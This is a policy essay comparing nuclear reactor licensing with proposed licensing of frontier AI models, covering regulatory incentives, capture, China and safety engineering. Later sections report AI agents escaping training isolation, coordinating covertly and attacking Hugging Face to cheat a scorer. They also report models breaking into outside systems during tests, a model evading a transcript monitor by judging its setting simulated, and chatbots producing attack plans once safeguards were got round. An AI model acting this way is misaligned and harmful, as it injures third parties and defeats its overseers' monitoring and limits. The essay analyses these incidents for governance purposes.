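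The loss from withholding a license depends on what the license is for. An unbuilt reactor generates no electricity, but a company waiting for permission to release its newest model can go on selling the previous one. The public would go without the new model's improvements during the review. That could still be a large loss if reviews took years, or if companies needed each new model to build the next.

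### Blame for accidents and none for delay

Critics expect an AI agency to repeat the NRC's behaviour because they think its officials would face the same incentives. An official can make the mistake of approving a product that turns out to be harmful, or of refusing or delaying one that would have done more good than harm. The first mistake has identifiable victims, and journalists and legislators ask who signed the approval. After the second, the people who would have benefited usually don't know it. For example, nobody can identify the people who would have lived if a reactor had replaced a coal plant.

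Suppose a product has a 1 percent chance of killing 100 people and a 99 percent chance of saving ten. On average it would kill one person and save nearly ten, so an official who counted every life equally would approve it, but one who expected blame for the deaths and no credit for the rescues would refuse it. She could also ask for another study, which lowers her chance of being blamed and has little downside for her. If enough officials do this, reviews get longer without anyone deciding that they should. Andreessen makes the same point with the distinction between the seen and the unseen, which he takes from the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat.

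In an October 2025 essay on redesigning nuclear regulation, the energy technology writer Austin Vernon argues that the parts of a nuclear plant can affect one another in so many ways that it is extremely hard to verify that the whole is safe. Somebody still has to authorise it, and approving something that contributes to a serious accident "kills careers" and can mean years of legal trouble. As a result, he writes, "Even the slightest concern is enough to delay."

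This reasoning probably applies to AI too. An examiner approving a model after tests that cover only a sample of its behaviour would have even less certainty than a reactor engineer. But Vernon is describing company engineers and executives as well as regulators, so a dangerous industry would keep some of this caution even without a licensing agency.

Regulators are also sometimes too lenient. In the 1960s many critics thought the Atomic Energy Commission was too lax, and the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which later crashed. An agency that depends on an industry for information, or shares its ambitions, has reasons to approve what the industry proposes. Regulators fear blame most after a well-known accident, and less when an industry has powerful supporters.

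The benefits that a regulator prevents are sometimes visible. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to keep foreign nationals away from Anthropic's best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company temporarily disabled both. OpenAI made significant changes to another model, Sol, at the government's request. Eastland and Cook reported in Bloomberg that both companies called the measures excessive, and that by July the administration was considering an independent regulator with more industry input, partly to answer such complaints. Companies and customers notice at once when a product disappears, but they have more trouble showing what they have lost when the government refuses to approve a model that nobody outside the company has used. The blame argument therefore applies better to refusals than to withdrawals.

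Supporters of licensing can reply that Congress decides what a regulator must consider. It tried this in 2024, when it ordered a new mission statement for the NRC because of growing recognition of nuclear power's benefits, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). The law that creates an AI agency could require the agency to weigh benefits from the start, and Sunstein similarly suggests that such an agency should generally consider costs and benefits.

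A mission statement would not change who gets the blame after an accident, however. Vernon describes a proposal by Jack Devanney, the founder of the reactor company ThorCon, that would change the agency's own interests. Devanney wants to replace the NRC's hourly fees with a tax on every megawatt-hour that reactors produce, so that the regulator would have more money when plants ran safely for more hours. A levy on the use of licensed models could similarly fund an AI agency. The agency would then have a financial interest in the industry's growth, much like the conflict of interest that led Congress to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission. The benefits of AI would also be harder to count than those of electricity, because a megawatt-hour has a market price and nobody knows in advance which discoveries a new model will make possible.

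### Compliance costs and the largest companies

Critics also distrust licensing because some of the largest companies have asked for it. Much of the cost of satisfying a regulator is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $50 million safety review would use 0.25 percent of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales, but it would exceed the entire revenue of a start-up with $40 million in sales. The large company could also keep earning money from its existing products during the review, while the start-up would be paying its staff with investors' money. A rule can therefore raise an established company's costs and still increase its profits if it keeps enough competitors out.

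This worried some of the people at the 2023 hearing who wanted regulation. Altman said that very few companies could afford to develop the most advanced models, which he saw as an advantage because the new agency would have only a few to watch. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who favoured FDA-style licensing, warned of regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the agency that regulates them or benefit from its rules. A few big companies could afford to comply with complicated regulations, which would protect them from smaller competitors.

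Andreessen thinks this is the main reason large AI companies want regulation. He borrows economists' story of the Baptists and the bootleggers. Baptists supported Prohibition because they believed alcohol was evil, and bootleggers profited because it removed their legal competitors. In his version, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and the chief executives who ask for regulation are the bootleggers. He predicts rules like those of the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He says only two to four companies would be able to comply, and they would form "a permanent cartel". Andreessen also has a financial interest, because his firm invests in start-ups that would have to pay for compliance.

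In *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI*, Pethokoukis explains that the law professor Eric Goldman expects high compliance costs to leave the industry with a few large companies. Those companies would be so powerful that regulators would feel pressure to intervene again, which would raise costs further and drive out more competitors.

David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and still co-chairs his council of science advisers, has made the accusation of regulatory capture most directly. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow its most advanced work, and Altman agreed. Sacks replied that the two had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and could slow down whenever they liked. In his post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprinted, he told them to stop pretending that they needed an approval process,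 or outside evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". He wrote that refusing to slow down without new regulation would show that their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

A company can ask for a good rule for selfish reasons, so its motive is a reason to read the proposal closely but doesn't settle whether the proposal is wise. The companies have also behaved less consistently than the theory predicts. Thierer accused OpenAI of trying to use regulation against its competitors, but he also said that companies became less keen on regulation after they read the detailed proposals and worked out what it would cost them. Altman's retreat between 2023 and 2025 fits that account. If licensing simply benefited the largest companies, they would have little reason to change their minds.

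The usual reply to the argument about small companies is to exempt them. A law could apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, a compute threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggested as a first filter. This would answer Sacks's objection about companies that are not at the frontier. It would also exempt most start-ups, because they build on other companies' models or train much smaller ones. The few that could afford a frontier training run could probably also afford a review.

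An exemption would leave a smaller problem. A growing company would cross the threshold just as it began to compete with the leaders, and would have to learn a licensing process that the leaders already knew well. A fixed threshold would also catch more companies every year as computation became cheaper. Congress could raise the threshold over time, charge fees in proportion to revenue, and pay for first-time applicants' tests, which would cost taxpayers little compared with the price of a frontier model.

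### The race with China

Sacks's other main argument is that a delay in the United States would help China. In June 2026 he told Fox Business (*Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*) that "an FDA for AI" could make the United States lose its lead, which he put at only six to nine months.

Sacks returned to the subject on 17 July, the day after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), the model beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (the parts of websites and apps that users see). Sacks said that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. One likely target was Anthropic, which five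 weeks earlier had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests.

Kimi K3 is weak evidence about licensing, because Moonshot caught up on these tests while American companies had no general duty to get approval. It does support Sacks's claim that the American lead is short. Even the 18-month deadline that Trump set for decisions on new reactors is two to three times as long as the lead Sacks estimated, so an AI agency that worked at the NRC's pace could use up the whole lead. A review of a few weeks would do much less harm. Regulators could also let a company continue its research while they decided whether it could release a model.

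By September, Sacks was less worried about delay. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, and said he would support their decision, though he repeated that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. A voluntary six-month pause would delay the country as much as a compulsory one, so in September he was objecting mainly to giving the government the decision.

Sacks explained that objection in November, after the Democrats had won control of Congress. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) quotes him as expecting a federal AI department that would withhold approval from a model until its developer dealt with the regulators' concerns, including concerns about misinformation. He said this would lead to "a surveillance and censorship state". Nuclear regulation has no equivalent problem, because a reactor licence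 gives the NRC no influence over what people read. The main AI licensing bill, from Sanders and Casar, is about superintelligence and dangerous abilities, so Sacks is predicting how officials would abuse the power to license models. The June restrictions on Anthropic show that a government can also interfere with models without a licensing law, and Sacks defended the administration's position at the time.

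Some critics of licensing still want AI companies to have legal duties. Sacks prefers product liability, under which a company pays for the damage its product causes, and he thinks this already gives Anthropic and OpenAI a strong reason to be careful. Europe's strict product-liability rules start on 9 December (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Supporters of licensing argue that nobody can compensate for a catastrophe, and liability does not solve that problem. A government can also use liability together with licensing, as the United States does for reactors. Pethokoukis would keep some outside scrutiny of frontier models, but he rejected an FDA-like approval process for them in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials with its ability to help hackers (Pethokoukis 2026, *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission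 slip*).

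## The case for borrowing nuclear safety methods without licensing models

In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), an essay for Time magazine, Heidy Khlaaf argues that AI companies should adopt the nuclear industry's engineering methods but that a general licence for AI models would be a mistake. Khlaaf is an engineer who, according to DailyAI, used to assess and verify the safety of nuclear plants. Her essay appeared five months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Other researchers reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Some would regulate the uses of AI instead of the models, and others doubt that any government could run a licensing scheme well.

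### The companies' two messages

Khlaaf accuses AI companies of sending conflicting messages. They compared the danger of future AI with nuclear war, and Altman asked for federal licences. But Altman also called the draft of the European Union's AI Act over-regulation. He said that OpenAI's existing systems were not high-risk and that the company would stop operating if it could not comply. Khlaaf thought the draft very mild compared with the requirements for nuclear operators.

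The two messages are logically compatible, because today's models could be fairly harmless and much more capable ones dangerous. Khlaaf's answer comes from safety engineering, which assumes that small failures can combine into a catastrophe. Nuclear regulators set separate rules for a plant's fuel, hardware, software and even concrete, although none of these could cause a disaster alone. If today's models are the foundation of more powerful ones, she argues, their faults need attention now. The harms she lists are algorithmic discrimination and cheaper disinformation and cyberattacks. In her view, a company that cannot control the mechanisms behind these harms has no technical basis for controlling larger ones.

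Her example is the 2003 blackout in northeastern North America, which she attributes to a small software bug. The bug silenced a utility's alarms, but the blackout began when power lines touched overgrown trees. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant followed the same pattern. In a later report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf describe how fairly minor equipment failures grew into a partial meltdown because the operators lacked information and training, and deliberately suspended their most essential safety system.

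The principle applies less well to AI. A biased hiring tool and a model that helps a hacker may both result from a developer's poor understanding of its own models, but fixing the bias would not necessarily stop the other model from helping hackers. Khlaaf's argument is more convincing if fixing known faults is seen as a test of competence. A company that cannot correct the faults it knows about gives regulators little reason to trust it with more dangerous systems.

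Khlaaf's charge of inconsistency has lost some force since 2023. By July 2026 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had published detailed views within five weeks of one another, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that all three wanted regulation of frontier models as soon as possible, so they were no longer talking only about distant systems. Rules for frontier models would still do little about biased hiring software and the other everyday harms that she wanted governments to deal with first.

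### Defining what needs a licence

Khlaaf objects to licensing on the grounds that AI systems do not have "any unique software components". They run on ordinary hardware and software, and she dates the neural networks behind generative AI to the 1970s. A licensing law would have to define AI, and she expects any definition to cover a great deal of other software, which would leave only a privileged few with access to the basic building blocks of new technology.

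Governments have already had trouble defining AI. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to list the US federal government's uses of AI, which took about 30 students more than a year, partly because officials had such different ideas of what AI was. Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its facial scanning as AI in its public list. In New York City, officials worried that rules on automated decisions would cover "every calculator and Excel document".

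A supporter of licensing could reply that reactors also consist mostly of ordinary parts. The NRC licenses the assembled plant, and Khlaaf stresses that the danger comes from the combination. But a reactor contains nuclear fuel, which regulators can define, weigh and track, and software has no close equivalent. Licensing proposals for AI usually use the amount of computation in training instead, and would apply to a small number of models. Her objection is therefore much stronger against a licence for AI in general than against one for the few most capable models.

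### Software inside a nuclear plant

Khlaaf says that nuclear-level safety methods already exist for the kinds of hardware, software and data that AI companies use, and that the companies could adopt them for high-risk applications at any time. One example is the reactor protection system, which shuts a reactor down when something goes wrong. Sensors measure quantities such as pressure, temperature and neutron level. If a measurement passes a fixed limit, the system releases the control rods, which stop the chain reaction. Engineers derive the limit and the permitted response time from the analysis of design basis accidents. When a plant's owner wants to replace old analogue circuits with a computer, the regulator can check the computer against that defined function.

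NRC reviewers examine how a company developed its software as well as the finished equipment. The company has to trace each safety requirement through the design and the code to a test, and people independent of the programmers have to check the work. The system must also keep working if any single part fails, so many plants have four separate channels of sensors and shut the reactor down when any two detect a problem.

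Software makes this protection less reliable, because four channels that run the same program can all fail because of the same bug, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A standard remedy is a backup that works in a different way, such as a hard-wired circuit. In 2023 the NRC's commissioners gave applicants more freedom to justify other solutions with risk estimates.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects two kinds of evidence for important safety software. The developer has to show that it followed high standards throughout production, and independent specialists have to examine and test the finished program. Before the Sizewell B plant started up in 1995, analysts used mathematical methods to check the code of its main protection system against its specification. The plant also has a second protection system that does not depend on software.

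A large language model would fail such a review at the first step. Nobody writes down what it should output for every input, and no engineer can point to the weights that carry out a particular requirement. Guerra and Khlaaf add that nuclear engineers must document everything that goes into a safety system throughout its development, whereas the sources of a commercial model's training data are often unknown.

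Nuclear regulators have prepared for AI in plants rather than banning it. In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the NRC sorted possible uses by autonomy, from systems that give people information to systems that make decisions without human oversight. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, published in 2024 by the NRC, the ONR and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, advises developers to start with existing safety and security engineering, and to consider how serious a failure would be and how much the AI could do without a person. Under this approach, a model would need modest checks to search maintenance records but far stronger evidence to operate a safety valve. The regulators focused on the model's job in the plant and did not propose licensing the model itself.

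Guerra and Khlaaf think that even drafting licence applications can be too risky a job for AI. Microsoft and several nuclear companies want language models to do this, which they say would save a great deal of time. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that engineers come to understand a plant's dangers by writing its safety case, the structured argument that it is safe enough for its stated use. A model could also produce a convincing document with subtle errors, and reviewers might miss them because people tend to trust automated output. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a review by NASA researchers who found no substantiated evidence that language models can properly write such arguments.

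They also point out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored below 50 percent on a test of short factual questions, whereas nuclear systems need reliability of 95 to 99 percent. This comparison is weak because the test dates from 2024, its designers chose questions that models found difficult, and recalling obscure facts is a different task from drafting a document with the plant's records at hand. Their point about understanding would apply even to a very accurate model, because the people who run the plant still have to know why it is safe.

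### Rules for uses, and resilience

The nuclear method requires a defined function, so a regulator can apply it to a general-purpose model only after somebody puts the model to a specific use. This is one reason to regulate uses rather than models. Under use-based regulation, the FDA would judge AI in medical devices, transport regulators would judge AI in vehicles, and the same model could face strict rules in one use and none in another. The FDA had approved 950 AI-enabled devices by August 2024, the first of them in 1995, according to Guha and colleagues. It has also begun to agree with manufacturers in advance on limited updates they can make without a new approval.

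A paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution argues that regulating frontier AI development is far less feasible than regulating how AI is used. Hundreds of institutions in dozens of countries do the research, the knowledge is public, and anyone can buy computing power, so no country can decide which abilities will exist. This argument is more convincing for abilities that are a few years old than for the newest ones, because few organisations can afford a frontier training run. The AI Frontiers commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) also favours rules for particular sectors, though it discusses the control of nuclear weapons rather than power stations.

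Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, opposed licensing in 2023 as neither feasible nor effective. They made a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to arrive over decades because companies and public bodies are slow to reorganise their work around new technology. In their view, safety depends heavily on the setting in which people use a model. A salesperson and a fraudster could both request the same polite business email, and the model often lacks the context to distinguish them. An email filter or a bank's fraud check has more information for detecting the fraud.

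They therefore want governments to invest in resilience, the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. Examples include better cybersecurity, wider access to AI for people who defend computer systems, and more incident reporting. They also warn that restricting powerful models to a few companies would make society more fragile, because a flaw in one model could affect everyone who relied on it. Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure. Sector regulators could miss it, since each would see only its own industry's use of the model.

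Resilience works better against harms that people can repair, such as a software flaw that a company can patch within days, than against irreversible ones such as a pandemic. Slow adoption by businesses also gives little protection against criminals, who can use a new model as soon as they have access to it. Despite these limits, a government could build better defences whether or not it licensed models.

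### Whether a government could run a licensing scheme

Guha and colleagues ask whether licensing would reduce the harms it is meant to reduce, and whether it would damage other public goals. Their main example is biological weapons. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots suggested four possible pandemic pathogens within an hour to students without scientific training, and explained how to produce them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They thought governments might do more good by inspecting laboratories outside the industry's gene-synthesis consortium, because those laboratories might be willing to make dangerous strains. The comparison with Wikipedia cannot show how much a 2026 model would help, but the case for inspecting laboratories does not depend on that.

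They also doubt that officials could decide what a model must do to earn a licence. A crash test can imitate real collisions because everyone knows what a car is for, but a frontier model is "taskless", in the researchers' term, and its developer may not know most of its eventual uses. Officials would also have to decide which updates were large enough to require a new licence. If small updates required one, developers might wait weeks to fix a security flaw, but if only very large updates did, a company could change a model substantially after approval.

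Licensing would also be difficult to enforce, because the government already struggles to hire AI specialists, more models would reach any fixed level of ability each year, and developers abroad could ignore the law. Guha and colleagues also argue that outsiders often find faults in openly available models, so a licence that kept such models off the market could hide problems it was supposed to reveal. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a shorter version of their argument, estimates that setting up an agency and its standards would take months, if not years.

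The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a further objection to government approval before release. It argues that an official certificate would give "at most a false sense of security", because developers with full access to their own models cannot predict or eliminate false answers. A reactor licence does not guarantee safety either, because adequate protection allows some risk, but the NRC can specify in considerable detail what its licence covers.

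American law also makes licensing harder. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, take the possibility of catastrophe seriously but warn that the constitutional protection of free speech may cover some model algorithms or outputs. An agency would also need clear authority from Congress and would have to follow administrative procedures. Mark and Scher conclude that these limits constrain licensing but do not rule it out.

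Guha and colleagues would start with incident reporting, so that the government learns about new dangers, and with audits by people with no other financial ties to the company. They oppose a single AI superregulator because at least eight federal agencies already have some authority over AI and know their own fields better. Nuclear regulation also uses incident reports and independent checks, so these proposals resemble Khlaaf's in borrowing methods without the licence. But Guha and colleagues acknowledge that an audit would work like a licence if the government had to review it before a company could deploy its model.

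### Harm before any regulated use

Supporters of licensing reply that some harms could occur before there is a use to regulate. Anderljung and colleagues suggested licensing development because a model could be stolen or could cause harm during testing. Guha and colleagues note another reason supporters give, which is that a company might never release its most capable model and instead use it privately to design products that it then sells. In these cases the FDA would have no medical device to examine, and no other sector regulator would have a reason to inspect the company. Sector regulators would not have covered the July 2026 incident at OpenAI either.

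Rules for developers could fill this gap even while regulators know too little to write detailed standards. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad legal duties, such as a duty to develop frontier models safely, while regulators and outside experts closely watch how companies carry them out. The rules would become more specific as regulators learned more. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest, and that officials can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Broad duties, however, give companies less certainty than detailed rules and cost more to enforce.

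This approach answers part of Guha and colleagues' objection about missing standards, and it does not require a licence. Congress could impose safety duties from the first day of training and punish violations without making developers wait for permission. The gap between sector regulators is therefore a strong argument for regulating developers directly but a weaker one for licensing them.

Khlaaf's approach is similarly hard to enforce. Nuclear companies trace their software requirements and pay for independent checks partly because they cannot run the plant otherwise. Guerra and Khlaaf credit the industry's safety record to its safety practices and regulations, and describe licensing as a series of authorisations that keeps the regulator involved from design to decommissioning. A regulator can already refuse a hospital supplier or nuclear plant that wants to use AI, but not an American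 developer that uses a new model only on its own computers. Unless Congress required the nuclear methods, that developer could choose whether to adopt them.

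## How the hazards of reactors and general-purpose models differ

The NRC's licensing steps suit a hazard that engineers can measure and that begins when workers load fuel into a reactor at a known address. Frontier models differ from reactors on all of these points. Most of the differences make models harder to license, and one suggests that requiring a licence only for public release would be too late.

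### The source of harm

The danger in a reactor comes from the radioactive material in its fuel. Splitting uranium atoms leaves fragments such as iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days, and caesium-137, which takes about 30 years. Engineers can calculate how much of each a core contains from how long and at what power the reactor has run, and an accident cannot release more than that. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission started from this maximum. It assumed that half of a reactor's fission products escaped near a city, and made a crude estimate of 3,400 deaths.

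Nobody can calculate the maximum harm a model could cause. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had unusual access to Anthropic's private data in 2026 and still could not settle how capable the company's models were. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR acknowledges in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot check METR's judgement.

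An NRC reviewer can ask how much radioactive material could escape and require barriers strong enough for that amount. An AI regulator would have to use tests that competent people interpret differently to decide how much protection a model needs. The regulator could include a safety margin and repeat the tests as the developer learned more. The disagreement over Anthropic concerned an early warning, and both sides thought the risk of catastrophe was low, so evaluators can say something useful about a model without knowing its limits.

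### The routes to harm

Radiation from a reactor can hurt the public on a large scale only if radioactive material gets past the fuel's metal tubes, the cooling system and the containment building. Designers can therefore concentrate on stopping the chain reaction, cooling the fuel and keeping the material inside. They may overlook a sequence of failures, as they did at Fukushima, but such a sequence still causes harm by breaching the same barriers.

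A model can cause harm through anything that people or software let it do. In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip did little damage because the site marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. But an engineer listing possible accidents would probably not have thought of this one.

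David Victor, who studies innovation and public policy at the University of California San Diego, separates the risks of inventing a technology from the risks of operating it. In a KPBS radio interview, *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he said that experience with nuclear power mostly concerns operation. His example of invention risk was genetic engineering, where researchers can make an organism that escapes from the laboratory. AI has both kinds of risk, so a regulator that copied only the NRC would miss part of the problem.

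A licence cannot list every way a general-purpose model might cause harm, but it could cover a few severe outcomes, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical computer systems, and leave lesser harms, such as a false police tip, to ordinary law. The regulator would have to accept that a severe outcome missing from its list could still happen.

### Location

Because a reactor stays in one place, the government can plan for an accident there. Around a large American plant, officials prepare to evacuate or shelter people within about 10 miles and to protect food and water within about 50. The operator must be able to alert state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. Fallout can still spread beyond these planning zones. Chernobyl's reached Sweden, where workers detected it before the Soviet government announced the disaster.

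Developers train a model in particular data centres, which an inspector could visit, but the model's actions can reach any computer on the internet. Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear analogy often object that AI is digital and hard to detect. Most of them are thinking of nuclear weapons, but the difference also matters when AI is compared with power stations. People who live near a frontier developer are no more exposed to its models than anyone else, so legislators who modelled a law on reactor hearings would have to decide who could contest a licence application.

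The emergency plan would consist mostly of telling people quickly that a model had reached their systems. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics website. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made this public on 24 September and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it, the Associated Press reports. The site held aggregate data, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information. A licence could set a deadline for such warnings, as the NRC does, but a deadline that starts when the company notices the intrusion would help little if it noticed months late.

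### When the danger begins

Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive, and a reactor without fuel cannot have a nuclear accident. The NRC can therefore let a company finish most of the plant before deciding whether to let it operate. By contrast, several AI incidents in 2026 happened before the public could use the models involved.

The largest was the July incident that Sanders and Casar cite, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. During training in May, agents that should have been isolated began leaving messages for one another and reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know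 how significant it was. The company then resumed testing. Agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what happened. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could cheat. The investigators concentrated on one week and did not examine the earlier incidents in training, for which OpenAI's account is the main source.

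OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but the outside firm running the tests had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. According to the Associated Press, Google and Meta have also acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems during security tests.

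In September an OpenAI model in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet* reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models and later resumed it with internet access cut off until stronger safeguards are ready.

An unreleased model can also have large effects without breaking into anything. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the company had built the models responsible over the previous six months and had not released them. Employees estimated that the best one made them about 12 times as productive, though METR collected these figures through informal polls and interviews.

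Cases like these support Anderljung and colleagues' suggestion to require a licence for development, or at least to set legal rules for testing. Testing rules alone might have prevented the Anthropic incidents, because a routine check would have found the open connection.

A regulator would also have to consider that testing can itself be dangerous. Companies deliberately remove some safeguards before a security test, because testers cannot measure how well a model could help hackers if it refuses to help them. A licence that required more of these tests would create more chances for an accident. Reactor operators face a similar problem, and Chernobyl's explosion followed a badly run safety test. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm that a test environment is sealed, state what the model may access and monitor each run live. A government could require these precautions whether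 or not it licensed models.

### Physics and learned behaviour

In an ordinary water-cooled reactor, rising temperatures help to limit a surge in power. Hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons without splitting, and hotter water is less dense, so it slows fewer neutrons to the speed at which they split uranium easily. Both effects weaken the chain reaction. The Chernobyl design lacked part of this protection, and at low power its output could rise as cooling water turned to steam. Even a good design needs cooling after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive fragments of split atoms keep producing heat. This heat melted the fuel at Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

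A model's behaviour comes from training, and no physical law makes a model more cautious when a task goes badly. In OpenAI's case, difficulty seems to have made its models less cautious. The models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident came from those 198. Some agents took greater risks as they spent more reasoning effort on a problem.

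Developers can also misjudge why a model acted as it did. In July Anthropic described its incidents as close to operational failures, because the models had written that the internet they were using was a simulation. After further study, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote. The company reran parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 usually continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, was much less likely to continue once the transcript hinted that nobody had authorised the attack.

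Anthropic says that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since built a simulation of the same kind of exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time and two newer models did so roughly 30 percent of the time. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so their behaviour on real systems could be better or worse.

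A nuclear engineer can use established equations to predict how a reactor will respond to a broken pipe, then check the prediction with experiments. An examiner of AI models would have to test each new model afresh, and would not know whether it behaved the same way outside the test. A licence should therefore rely partly on protections that work even if the model misbehaves. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviours in its incidents, but a separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to classify the setting as fake. Blocking internet access would not have depended on the model's reasoning.

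### Deliberate misuse

American nuclear plants also have to guard against sabotage. The NRC defines a hypothetical attacking force, which may have help from an employee, that each plant's guards must be able to defeat, and it tests them with mock attacks. Plants do not have to be able to repel an enemy state, which the government treats as a matter for the armed forces. The public buys a plant's electricity but never operates its reactor, so an attacker has to get inside or interfere with the equipment from outside.

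An AI company's customers instruct its model directly. Between December 2025 and October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested whether popular chatbots would help plan attacks. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced a plan for either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid within 12 hours. At least one refused until the investigators got round its safeguards.

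The GAO said that the details were not novel and many were available online, but that the chatbots did in hours what could otherwise have taken weeks or months. Some of the plans contained mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place. Google replied that the GAO had tested earlier models, and Anthropic said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. The GAO's investigators were professionals and did not carry out any attack, so their test is better evidence that safeguards fail than that chatbots enable attacks by people who could not otherwise carry them out.

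Nuclear security rules mainly aim to keep attackers out. An AI licence would also need rules about legitimate customers, including how a company checks who they are and when it must refuse or report them. It would also need to cover people who modify open-weight models, whom the developer cannot control.

### The benefits

A reactor produces electricity, and its radioactive waste is an unwanted by-product. A containment building can hold back radioactive material without reducing the electricity the plant sells. In a model, the same skill is often both the benefit and the danger. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its computers or help a criminal break into them, and a safeguard that blocks all such requests prevents both uses.

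Companies already deal with this by giving some users more access than others. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that some evaluators and early-access partners use models with weaker safeguards for testing and defensive work. A licence could similarly allow teaching and programming help for everyone but restrict security research to approved users. This would preserve more of the benefit than refusing to license the model. It would also make the licence more complicated, because the regulator would have to judge which uses and customers deserved access, which the NRC does not do for buyers of electricity.

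### The accident records

The world's nuclear power plants have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and three accidents dominate public discussion. In 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but the containment building held almost all the radioactive material, and researchers have not established that the radiation killed anyone. In 1986 the explosion and fire at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and the authorities moved some 350,000 people. Estimates of the cancer deaths it will cause are disputed and range from several thousand to tens of thousands. In 2011 three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. More than 2,000 people died from the strain of the evacuation and its aftermath, while radiation has killed few if any.

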